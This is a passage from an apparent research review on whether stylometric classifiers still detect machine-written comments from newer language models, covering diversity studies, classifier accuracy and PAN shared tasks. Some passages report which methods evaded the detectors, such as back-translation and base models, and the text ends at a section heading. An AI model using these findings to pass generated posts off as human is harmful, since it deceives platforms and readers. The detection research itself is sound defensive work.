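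The most direct evidence on simple measures comes from posts about disasters. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) took 3,000 real posts from nine disasters, extracted the facts from each, and had a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B write a new post from those facts. Fourteen ready-made detector set-ups had AUROCs between 0.402 and 0.517, about the same as guessing. A classifier that used only seven surface features reached 0.784. Zhou and Zhan examined surface cues including hashtags, punctuation, length, and repost markers.

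That result only partly supports stylometry. Zhou and Zhan also retrained the neural detector OSM-Det on disaster posts. Its AUROC for telling original human posts from factual machine posts was 0.733, but fell to 0.594 after they evened out the surface differences. Much of what a retrained detector finds may therefore be formatting that depends on how the experimenters built the data set. The detector also separated the machine-written posts from more emotional versions of the same posts, although a model had written both, so it was reacting to tone as well as authorship.

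Ready-made detectors can fail on longer texts too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary excerpts of up to 450 words. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts that models had written from prompts, but only 3% of those by versions of ChatGPT fine-tuned on a single author's books. It flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned models' excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not retrain either detector on the new excerpts, and a new classifier trained on them might have done better.

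In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, fine-tuning sometimes made replies easier to detect, perhaps because most of their models were small and their prompts already contained examples of each user's writing. The large drop in detectability for GPT-4o came from one combination of model, data and task, so other fine-tuned bots may be easier or harder to detect.

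## Whether newer models write with more variety

The hypothesis that better models will defeat stylometry assumes that models write with more variety as they improve. Variety can mean varied vocabulary within one text, differences among a model's many texts, or a style that changes with the occasion. Recent studies have measured all three, and they show little sign that added variety is making newer models write more like people.

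### Vocabulary within one text

In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) asked 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT to write essays on whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o4-mini and GPT-4.5 each wrote 30 essays. One measure was the moving-average type-token ratio with a 50-word window.

On this measure, the models' vocabulary was much richer than the human writers'. The reported effect size corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations between the two averages. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this measure alone would have an AUROC of about 0.96. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about the same, GPT-4.5 scored higher, and o4-mini scored higher still. The newer models wrote more varied text, but this moved them further from the human average because the older models were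 already above it.

The effect would be different for a model that started out less varied than people. Kendro and colleagues cite a study by Wen and Laporte in which GPT-3.5's stories had a less varied vocabulary than human stories, and GPT-4's stories had a more varied one. When a measure rises past the human average, it stops being useful while the two averages are the same, then becomes useful again because the model now scores higher than people. A classifier trained when the model scored lower would then mislabel the newer model's texts.

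The essay experiment covers one question, one company's models and their default voice, and its 50-word window is longer than many comments.

### Variety of grammar in news writing

Grammar shows the opposite trend. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from 2023 and 2025 with openings that language models wrote from each article's headline and first three words. The six older models were base models from 2023, including four sizes of Llama. The six newer ones were instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

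The team analysed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built description of English. It identifies the constructions in a sentence, such as a noun phrase that is just a name, and gives each word a lexical type, which is a detailed grammatical category such as a verb that takes a clause as its object. Two verbs with the same grammar count as one type. "Lexical diversity" in this study therefore means variety in these types, so a text can have a rich vocabulary but few types.

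Gude and colleagues pooled all the sentences from each source and calculated two indices that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

$$H' = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here pᵢ is the share of uses that are construction (or lexical type) i. The Shannon index, H′, uses the word entropy formula with natural logarithms. The Simpson index, D, is the chance that two random draws are of different kinds, so it falls when Yule's K would rise. If a writer used four constructions equally often, H′ would be 1.39 and D would be 0.75. If one construction made up 70% of the uses and the other three 10% each, H′ would be 0.94 and D would be 0.48.

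Human news writing barely changed on either index between 2023 and 2025. The newer models used less diverse constructions and lexical types than the older ones, and the drop was larger for lexical types. People used the most diverse constructions. The older base models had the most diverse lexical types, ahead of the journalists, and the newer models ranked below both. The newer models' punctuation was also much less diverse on both indices.

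The newer models' sentences differed in length as well:

| Source | Average sentence length, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Newer, instruction-tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

Short sentences and fragments, which are common in comments, almost disappeared from the newer models' text. Gude and colleagues also found that these models avoided names, dates and measurements, and that GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. They suspect this comes from training models to avoid false statements. The set-up probably strengthened the tendency, because a headline gives a model few facts to report.

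These results cannot separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of instruction tuning and prompting. Every model from 2023 was a base model, and every newer one was instruction-tuned. The base models were prompted to continue the headline and the three words, while the tuned models had to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences, with no title or bullets. That instruction alone could remove many fragments. Mistral 7B appears in both generations at the same size, yet its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%, a drop that either tuning or prompting could explain. None of the newer models is more recent than 2024.

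The PNAS study by Reinhart and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning, because it compared how Llama continued long passages of human text with and without instruction tuning. The tuned models differed more from human writers, favouring a dense, noun-heavy style, and these differences persisted in larger models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites work by West and Potts in which tuned models did worse than base models on tasks that call for unpredictable output. Tuning is therefore a more likely cause of the narrower grammar than the passage of time. If so, an operator who wants more varied comments can start from a base model, and Pagan and colleagues found that base models' replies were the hardest to detect.

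### How much one model repeats itself

The indices that Gude and colleagues used mix variety within each paragraph with differences between paragraphs. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured the differences between texts directly. They put 279 open-ended questions to 18 models, collected 30 answers from each model to each question, and compared pairs of answers on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same question by the same model (D_intra), between two answers to the same question by different models (D_inter), and between two answers picked at random from the whole collection (D_random). They combined these into a similarity score:

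$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A score of 1 means that two different models' answers are as alike as two answers by one model. A score of 0 means that they are no more alike than random answers to different questions. Five of the measures show the range:

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
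| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Vocabulary richness (MTLD) | 21.6 | 38.2 | 46.5 | 0.33 |
| Punctuation marks (density) | 2.96 | 6.20 | 8.43 | 0.41 |
| Function-word profile | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.70 |
| Overall meaning | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |

The models' answers had similar meanings and fairly similar function words, but each model had its own way of opening an answer and its own level of vocabulary richness. Each model's style varied little, so two of its answers to the same question usually opened the same way.

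Qiu and colleagues then followed five families of models, with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, answers by the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers by different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that changed. Studies that compare only the overall meaning of answers miss this divergence between models, because by that measure the models converged.

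If the trend holds for comments, an account that runs on one newer model should be easier to recognise from many of its comments, because they will resemble one another more. But a detector trained on one company's model should work less well on another's. The evidence for comments is indirect. Qiu and colleagues compared models only with one another, in their default style, and several of the 25 measures concern lists and headings, which comments rarely contain.

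### Adapting to the occasion

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT-3.5 changes its style as much as people do between registers, the varieties of language used in settings such as essays, chats and encyclopedias. They took 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries and had the model write texts on the same topics. They measured the rates of 27 function words and used principal component analysis to combine rates that tend to rise and fall together into a few scores.

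On the main score, the human-written student essays and Wikipedia entries differed clearly. When the prompt asked for 1,000 words and told the model to pretend to be a student, ChatGPT's essays did not differ detectably from its encyclopedia entries (p = 0.70). With a plainer prompt and no set length, they did differ, but less than the human texts did. Within one register, though, ChatGPT's texts varied about as much on these scores as texts by 50 different people.

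This result comes from a single model in 2023. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models with people in five registers: conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news. Each prompt described the situation without quoting the original text. The team cut all texts to about 400 tokens, counted 67 grammatical features in each, and added up how much each feature varied from text to text. The models varied more than people in conversation and generally less in the other four registers, although Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within the human range in academic writing.

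Conversation is the closest of the five to social media comments, so this is the best evidence for the premise that models can be as varied as people. But the extra variety did not make the conversations more human. Nieth and colleagues measured the distance between two collections of texts with the maximum mean discrepancy. With k(x, y) as a score for how similar the feature counts of two texts are,

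$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{human},\text{human})} + \overline{k(\text{model},\text{model})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{human},\text{model})}$$

where the bars mean averages over all pairs. The result is close to zero when texts from different collections are as similar as texts from the same one. Two samples of human text were at most about 0.0025 apart in every register. All seven models were further from people than that in all five registers, and the gap was far larger in conversation than in instructions. The transcribed conversations were also more personal and involved than the generated ones.

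The two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, ahead of two models with 70 billion, so the largest models were not the most humanlike. Adding up to three examples of human text to the prompt usually helped only slightly.

### The dense style of recent models

Some of the newest models have a recognisable style of their own. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured habits that slow readers down. These habits include pairs of words that never occur together in a reference collection, stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), relative clauses without "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a person or an animal. The experiment covered chats, coding sessions and school essays by 14 models, including Claude Fable 5,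 Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

The nine strongest models all used rare word pairs and these unusual subjects more often than people did in subtitles, programming forums and student essays. In chat, most of them also stacked more nouns and placed related words further apart. The small Llama models were much closer to the students.

To separate wording from subject matter, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the habits became rarer, which suggests that the models had used them where plainer wording would have said the same thing. Translation makes most writing plainer, so part of that drop would probably occur with human text too. But the drop also depended on training. It was smallest for the base version of the open model Olmo, larger for the instruction-tuned version and largest for the version trained for reasoning.

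Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics and coding, which rewards right answers and short text more than clarity. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a constraint keeping the model close to its original behavior, any penalty made it leave out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. The model also came to prefer leaving it out of phrases that were not in the training, such as "sure that". People include or omit the word depending on the context.

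Leaving out "that" could explain how vocabulary becomes richer while grammar becomes narrower. It removes a word that often repeats, which raises the type-token ratio. Always leaving out the word also removes a choice that human writers make differently from one sentence to the next. In the essay experiment, o4-mini had the richest vocabulary and was the only one of the four models built for reasoning. The link is an inference from separate studies, though, and one reasoning model is too few to test it.

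A newer model's AI style can be less dense than its predecessor's. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap in eight of them. Developers can evidently reduce this style, so it would be a poor long-term basis for a detector.

### Why studies disagree about lexical richness

Researchers have reported both richer and poorer vocabulary in machine text than in human text. Four studies show the conflict:

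| Study | Machine texts | Machine vocabulary compared with human | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Prompted prose, often 200 words or more | Richer | Yes, by comparing texts of similar length |
| Kendro and colleagues | Essays on one question | Richer | Yes, with a 50-word window |
| Dönmez and colleagues | Counterarguments for Reddit | Poorer | No, and the machine texts were probably longer |
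| Dawkins and colleagues | Tweets by Llama 3 8B | Poorer | No, and the machine tweets were longer |

AI-generated texts had a richer vocabulary than human ones in the two studies that controlled for length and a poorer one in the two that did not. Four studies are too few to prove that length is the main reason, but the pattern is what we would expect, because the type-token ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. The age of the models is a weaker explanation, because GPT-3.5 wrote some of the texts in both the Reddit study and the essay study.

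Genre and prompt also affect variety. ChatGPT-3.5's essays and encyclopedia entries had 18 content words among their 50 most frequent words, including "ethical" and "challenges", while the human texts had two. Using many content words adds new vocabulary, but repeating the same ones reduces variety. The net effect depends on how long the model stays on one topic, and a prompt that asks for several examples leads it to use new words.

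Comparing the same machine texts with different human writers can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's moving-average ratio is 0.80, while forum users average 0.76 and journalists 0.83. The model's vocabulary is then more varied than the forum users' but less varied than the journalists'. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites a 2025 study by Fredrick and Craven in which the direction of the difference did change with the make-up of the human group. The eight groups in the essay experiment, divided by education and first language, did not differ significantly in vocabulary, but all were online volunteers answering the same question.

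Kirichenko's own experiment shows how easily a conclusion can reverse when the author stays the same. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote 1,079 Russian texts for 45 tasks. Each task came with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko compared what the same model wrote for the same task under the neutral brief and the avoidance brief, and scored the texts in four ways:

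| Score | Change under the avoidance brief | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Style index with fixed weights, 0–100 | −1.77 | Less machine-like |
| Trained classifier, probability of "machine" | −0.094 | Less machine-like |
| Unpredictability to a Russian language model | +0.114 | Less machine-like |
| Rating by another language model, 0–100 | +0.52 | More machine-like |

The changes are small, but none is likely to be due to chance. The classifier's result covers only a third of the tasks, those that involved writing text to rank well in search engines.

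Kirichenko's style index is a weighted sum, so its change splits exactly into parts. Formatting lowered the index by 3.44 points and wording raised it by 1.67. Recalculated without formatting, the index rose by 2.03 points instead of falling. The avoidance brief therefore made the models' formatting less machine-like and their wording slightly more so, and whether their writing became less machine-like overall depends on whether the index includes formatting.

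Also, the human documents came from newspapers, journals and websites, while the machine documents came from the models' own interfaces. A classifier that used only the source of each document ranked human and machine texts perfectly in the typical test, slightly better than one that used 22 style measures. Differences in vocabulary in such a collection may therefore reflect the publication as much as the author. Kirichenko's texts were also far longer than comments, because the briefs asked for 1,200 to 1,800 words. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using matched human and machine messages.

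## Whether stylometric classifiers hold up on newer models

Models' writing has changed in several ways at once, so measuring the effect on detection requires running classifiers on it. Two large studies from 2026 do this. Shan and colleagues ran same-generator tests, training a new classifier on each generator's own text. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, also ran transfer tests on whole families of related models.

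### Fresh classifiers for eight open models

Shan and colleagues started with about 5,000 human texts, 1,000 each from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific preprint abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Eight open-weight models each generated about 5,000 texts in the same five genres. For every comparison, the team drew equal numbers of human and machine texts, trained the classifier on 80% of them and scored it on the rest. They repeated this ten times with new draws.

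A single classifier for all the genres and all eight generators was right 91.7% of the time. Classifiers for one genre each, covering the same eight generators, were right between 92.6% and 95.8% of the time. On a separate set of 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, the general classifier caught 80% of the machine texts at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones.

Accuracy varied much more between generators. The models come in pairs from four developers, and the numbers in their names are billions of parameters:

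| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 12B | 98.2% | 27B | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 8B | 97.8% | 70B | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 7B | 99.1% | 72B | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | 98.8% | 120B | 79.5% |

In three of the four families, the larger model was harder to detect. The classifier for GPT-OSS 20B misclassified one text in 80, and the one for GPT-OSS 120B misclassified one in five. These comparisons are better evidence that size affects detection than the earlier ones between unrelated models, because the models in each pair share a developer and much of their training method. The Gemma models were equally easy to detect, but they differ least in size.

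To find out which measures each classifier depended on, Shan and colleagues scrambled the values of one measure at a time, retrained the classifier and recorded how far its accuracy fell. Scrambling the type-token ratio lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B but not at all for GPT-OSS 120B, where burstiness (19 points) and word entropy (16 points) mattered most. These measures all come from the same word counts, so a classifier can partly replace one with the others, and the result doesn't prove that the larger model's type-token ratio matches people's. But only the smaller model's classifier needed that ratio, so a rule learned from one model would probably do badly on the other.

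The figure of 79.5%, which comes from one classifier for all the genres, also understates how well stylometry can do on GPT-OSS 120B. When Shan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each genre, accuracy on this model was 84.2% for scientific abstracts, 87.3% for Reddit answers, 89.9% for Wikipedia articles, 94.0% for WikiHow guides and 95.7% for stories. The single classifier probably did worse because it is a weighted sum, which gives each measure the same weight in every text. If a model writes longer texts than people in one genre and shorter ones in another, no single weight for length fits both.

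Mixing genres did not lower accuracy in the same way for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 96.5% to 99.3% on single genres and 97.8% on the mix. A platform would train on its own kind of text, so 87.3% is a better estimate than 79.5% of the accuracy it could expect on Reddit answers by GPT-OSS 120B. An accuracy of 87.3% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.75 between the human and machine answers, far more than there would be if stylometry had stopped working.

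### The results for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini

Shan and colleagues ran a smaller test on two commercial models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Each wrote 2,500 texts, 500 per genre. The classifier was right 82.1% of the time on Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% on GPT-5.4-mini. Judging by these figures and the table above, recent commercial models seem much harder to detect than most open ones.

Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on that reading. To study sampling temperature, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write 1,000 texts at a temperature of 0.7. The classifier was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% in the main experiment, even though the model, temperature and 14 measures were the same. If something about the smaller set-up made Llama look that much harder to detect, it could have done the same to Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini.

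Shan and colleagues warn that the temperature results are not comparable with the main ones because they come from a fixed subset of 1,000 prompts. They give no such warning about the results for the commercial models, and they did not rerun an open model on the same 2,500 prompts, which would have shown whether those results are comparable with the main ones.

The small number of texts is unlikely to explain the drop by itself. A classifier with 14 weights needs few examples, and the single-genre classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 96.5% with about 1,000 texts per class. Sampling error would be around one point. Something else probably differed, such as the prompts, the human texts used for comparison, or how the team processed the files.

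Both follow-up experiments seem to share the problem, judging by the measures the classifiers relied on. Two of the 14 measures are the shares of characters that are vowels and consonants. In the main experiment, the consonant share was among the five most important measures for only one of the eight generators, and the vowel share for none. In the follow-ups, the consonant share was in the top five for Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama at all three temperatures, and the vowel share was in the top five in four of these five cases. Llama's way of writing had not changed, so at least for Llama, the new ranking must come from the set-up. Both shares fall when a text contains more spaces, digits or symbols, so one possible cause is a difference in formatting or cleaning.

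The set-up most plausibly accounts for much of the gap between the commercial models and the open models that were easier to detect. If so, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini are roughly as detectable as Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. This is an inference, and the two commercial models could still be somewhat harder to detect than Llama. But the 82.1% and 78.6% results are not good evidence that detection is failing on newer models. This objection doesn't apply to the GPT-OSS 120B result, which comes from the main experiment.

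### A direct test of variety

The temperature experiment is still useful for comparing its own three settings, since whatever lowered the scores presumably affected all of them. It is also the most direct test of the idea that more varied writing escapes stylometry. The model and the prompts stayed the same, and only the randomness of the word choices changed:

| Temperature | Accuracy | Rank of type-token ratio | Rank of word entropy |
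|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82.2% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 80.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 79.5% | 1 | 5 |

As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy fell as the text became more random, but only by 2.7 points. With about 2,000 texts at each setting, the drop is roughly twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

The range of temperatures is wide enough to matter. At 0.3 a model mostly picks its most likely words, and at 1.0 it samples from its own probabilities unchanged. However, the team kept a second setting, top-p, at 0.9. This limits the model to the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability, so it excluded the rarest choices at every temperature. An operator could remove that limit and get more varied text, but with more mistakes.

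It is less clear why accuracy fell at all. In the main experiment, the average machine text had a type-token ratio two standard deviations above the human average. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this measure alone would classify 84% of texts correctly. A higher temperature should push the ratio further above the human average and so make detection easier. Shan and colleagues do not report the average ratio at each temperature, so it may have hardly changed. The declining rank of word entropy suggests that part of the drop in accuracy came from that measure.

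Raising the temperature also varies only individual word choices, whereas a more capable model might vary its tone, sentence types or the kind of thing it says. Those changes could have a larger effect, even if the effect of temperature is small.

### Generators missing from the training data

El Attar and colleagues covered more generators and far more measures than Shan and colleagues. They added Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2 to the 27 models in the MAGE collection, for a total of 30 generators from seven families. Their classifier was again a weighted sum, this time of 284 measures in 11 groups, such as grammar, emotion words, named people and places, and lexical richness.

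The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for machine texts and the F1 for human texts. El Attar and colleagues trained one classifier on each family's own output and another on the other six families, and tested both on the same family:

| Family | Macro F1, trained on this family | Macro F1, trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.913 | 0.715 |
| EleutherAI | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA | 0.786 | 0.692 |
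| FLAN-T5 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| BigScience | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| GLM | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| OpenAI | 0.555 | 0.610 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.624 |

The largest losses were for OPT and EleutherAI, which are mostly early base models with habits that the other families do not share. The OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo and two predecessors) were the hardest to detect even with a classifier trained on them, and detection improved slightly when the classifier was trained on all the other families instead. El Attar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that OpenAI's models share markers with many other language models.

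Macro F1 overstates the transfer problem, though. The average AUROC was 0.985 for classifiers trained on the model family being tested and 0.957 for those that were not. The measures still ranked the texts well, but the cut-off between the two labels was in the wrong place.

To see how this can happen, suppose a test set has 1,000 human texts and 100 machine texts. The cut-off is so low that the classifier catches 95 of the machine texts but also flags 300 of the human ones. Its accuracy is 72% and its macro F1 is 0.60. El Attar and colleagues report similar averages for unfamiliar families, 73% and 0.62. Raising the cut-off would remove most of the false alarms without retraining.

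This matters because moving a cut-off is much easier than retraining. A platform can set the cut-off using only human comments, with no examples from the new generator. For example, it could choose the cut-off at which the classifier flags 1% of the comments posted before language models were common. An AUROC does not measure how many machine comments the classifier would catch at that cut-off.

El Attar and colleagues also tested on kinds of text and model families that were both left out of training. The average AUROC barely changed, at 0.951, but macro F1 fell to 0.602. Macro F1 averaged 0.693 on arguments from r/ChangeMyView, the closest of the ten kinds of text to a comment thread.

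### GPT-4 against GPT-5.6-sol

The same study contains a rare comparison between an older and a much newer model on identical material. A classifier trained on all 30 generators and ten kinds of text had to label four new kinds of text by two new generators, GPT-4 from 2023 and the far more recent GPT-5.6-sol. Both models worked from the same human originals:

| Kind of text | AUROC, GPT-4 | AUROC, GPT-5.6-sol | Macro F1, GPT-4 | Macro F1, GPT-5.6-sol |
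|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.985 | 0.874 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.984 | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Dialogues | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.488 | 0.443 |
| All four together | 0.923 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.780 |

Across all four kinds of text, the chance that the classifier wrongly ranked a human text above a machine one doubled, from about 8% with GPT-4 to about 16% with GPT-5.6-sol. This is what one would expect if models are moving away from the ones the classifier learned from. On news articles, however, it separated GPT-5.6-sol's texts from human ones perfectly.

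These results don't show whether GPT-5.6-sol writes more like a person. El Attar and colleagues did not train a classifier on its texts, so retraining might recover the lost accuracy. Dawkins and colleagues recovered some accuracy when they retrained a neural detector on tweets by a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The poor results on dialogue are the most relevant to comments. With GPT-4, the classifier ranked dialogues fairly well but labelled them badly. A new cut-off would help, but at an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.76, even the best cut-off would leave many mistakes.

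The neural detector Longformer was no more robust to the change of generator and text. Its macro F1 fell from 0.907 on familiar generators and texts to 0.703 on GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol together, while that of the 284 measures fell only from 0.832 to 0.811. Most of the measures' advantage on these two models again came from the cut-off, since the AUROCs were nearly equal (0.892 for Longformer and 0.883 for the measures).

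### Training on more generators does not always help

Training a classifier on as many generators as possible to prepare it for unfamiliar ones can backfire, as one test on comments from r/ChangeMyView shows. El Attar and colleagues had two sets of machine-generated arguments from that forum. In the MAGE set, models continue a human comment. The other set came from Dönmez and colleagues, whose own classifier was right about 99% of the time on direct replies by GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral.

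A classifier trained on the MAGE arguments by all 30 generators was 48% accurate on the direct replies, slightly worse than guessing, and detected only 26% of the machine replies. A classifier trained only on the MAGE arguments by OpenAI and Llama models was 85% accurate on the GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama replies, and detected 90% of the machine replies. The training and test prompts differed in both cases, so having related generators in the training data mattered more than having the right kind of prompt.

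The second test left out Mistral's replies, so the comparison is imperfect, but that omission is unlikely to explain a 37-point difference. Many of the 30 generators are small or early models that write quite unlike a chatbot, and a classifier with one weight per measure has to compromise between them. For a platform, training data from a few models that operators probably use now may be more useful than a large collection from old ones.

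### Which measures carry over

El Attar and colleagues retrained the classifier without each of the 11 groups of measures in turn. Only removing lexical richness made a large difference. On familiar generators and texts, removing it lowered macro F1 by 14 points, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5. On GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, removing lexical richness lowered macro F1 by 24 points. For model families missing from the training data, the loss ranged from 3 points for EleutherAI to 18 for LLaMA, and removing any other group lowered macro F1 by at most 2.4 points.

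A classifier that used only the three measures of lexical richness had a macro F1 of 0.894 on GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, compared with 0.811 for one that used all 284 measures. Presumably the larger classifier had learned patterns from the other 281 measures that were specific to particular generators and genres, which led to errors on new ones.

One of the three measures behind this apparently strong support for lexical richness may separate human from machine text partly because of how the collection was built. It counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the collection, so it depends on all the other texts. The other two measures are the type-token ratio and lexical density. In MAGE, several models continue the same opening, so an unusual name or term in one continuation may turn up in another. The rest of the human original has no such near-copies.

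The type-token ratio also changes with the size of the collection. El Attar and colleagues calculated it separately for the training set of about 343,000 texts and the test set of about 60,000, and a word is more likely to be unique in the smaller set. That would shift the scores of human and machine texts alike, which may be one reason the cut-off was so often wrong while the ranking stayed good. The team did not remove the three measures one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the type-token ratio.

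Shan and colleagues provide independent support for the ratio, since all their measures depend only on the text. They compared an overall classifier with separate ones for each genre and each generator, 14 in total. The type-token ratio was among the five most important measures in 13 of them, and word entropy in 12. They then retrained with one generator or one genre left out at a time, and in all 13 cases higher values of both measures counted as evidence of a machine. However, they scored each retrained classifier only on the remaining generators, never on the one left out. The results therefore show that the ranking of the measures is stable, but not how accurate the classifiers would be on an unseen model.

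*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a competition entry that had to tell human-written solutions to problems from machine-written ones. All the training problems were in mathematics, while 84% of the test problems came from other subjects, mostly business and finance. Some of the best clues in training were useless in the test because they never occurred there. For example, 94% of the training solutions contained a "Final Answer" marker typical of one model, but none of the test solutions did.

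Condrey removed such clues and added seven measures of vocabulary, including Yule's K and the share of words used once. These measures raised macro F1 by 17 points on held-back mathematics problems, to 0.886, but by less than one point on the real test, to 0.690. Condrey classes them as independent of the subject. They can be calculated for any subject, but their link to human or machine authorship did not carry over from mathematics.

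The two findings are compatible if the range of writing in the training data matters. El Attar and colleagues trained on nine kinds of writing and tested on the tenth, and removing lexical richness lowered performance in all ten tests, by 2 to 28 points. Condrey trained on only one subject, and a classifier that has seen only one kind of writing cannot learn which differences in vocabulary come from the machine and which from the subject. By the same reasoning, weights learned from essays should be tested on comments before they are trusted.

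### Results from shared tasks

Researchers usually test classifiers on data they put together themselves, which makes it easy to tune the method to the data by accident. Shared tasks reduce this problem because the organisers hold back the test texts and run every entry on them. PAN has run such competitions on authorship for years, including Voight-Kampff, a task on detecting AI-generated text.

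*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of a competition to detect AI-written text. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote essays and imitations of nineteenth-century fiction. Their prompts contained summaries of human originals that were mostly 500 to 700 words long, with notes on the original writer's style. The organisers kept texts by OpenAI's o1 out of the training data because they had found earlier that detectors trained on other models often failed to recognise o1's writing. The best of the 24 entries had an average score of 0.99 out of 1.

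*StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that relied only on the frequencies of about 4,600 items, such as words in their dictionary form, sequences of up to four parts of speech, and pairs of grammatically linked words. The team trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on 563,571 texts from public collections. It scored 0.976 on one validation set and 0.897 in the final evaluation, which included texts that people had deliberately disguised. The organisers' simple baseline, based on word frequencies, scored 0.922.

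Ochab and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 12.4% of the human texts and missed 15.0% of the machine ones, while the best entry wrongly flagged 0.6% and missed 1.8%. Ochab and colleagues also tried a fixed list of 195 style measures, which consistently did worse than the thousands of frequencies. An earlier version of their method did badly on new genres. Trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, it had an F1 of 0.54 on reviews and news, while the best competitor reached 0.81.

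A partner competition invited teams to write machine texts that would fool the detectors. The rates at which the PAN entries missed these texts, averaged over all entries, are not specific to stylometry, but they bear on what makes text hard to detect:

| How the team produced the texts | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Persona prompts, Qwen3 8B | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 47% |
| Translation into another language and back, Qwen3 8B | 61% |
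| Translation through Hindi, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63% |

Each row is based on only 22 texts, so the figures are rough. Still, personas made almost no difference, as in the experiments on simulated users, while translating the text back and forth worked well for evading detection. Most surprisingly, the detectors missed nearly half of the texts from GPT-2, a 2019 model that is by far the least capable in the table. Text can escape a detector because it is unfamiliar, even when it is far from human writing.

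In the 2026 edition, Condrey entered a system that combined 44 style measures, sequences of characters and words, and a neural detector. It scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts and 0.891 on the new ones. The drop is consistent with newer models being harder to detect, but the new test may also have differed in its genres and in how its texts were disguised. Because the scores are for the combined system, it is impossible to tell how well the style measures worked by themselves.

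### From long answers to comments

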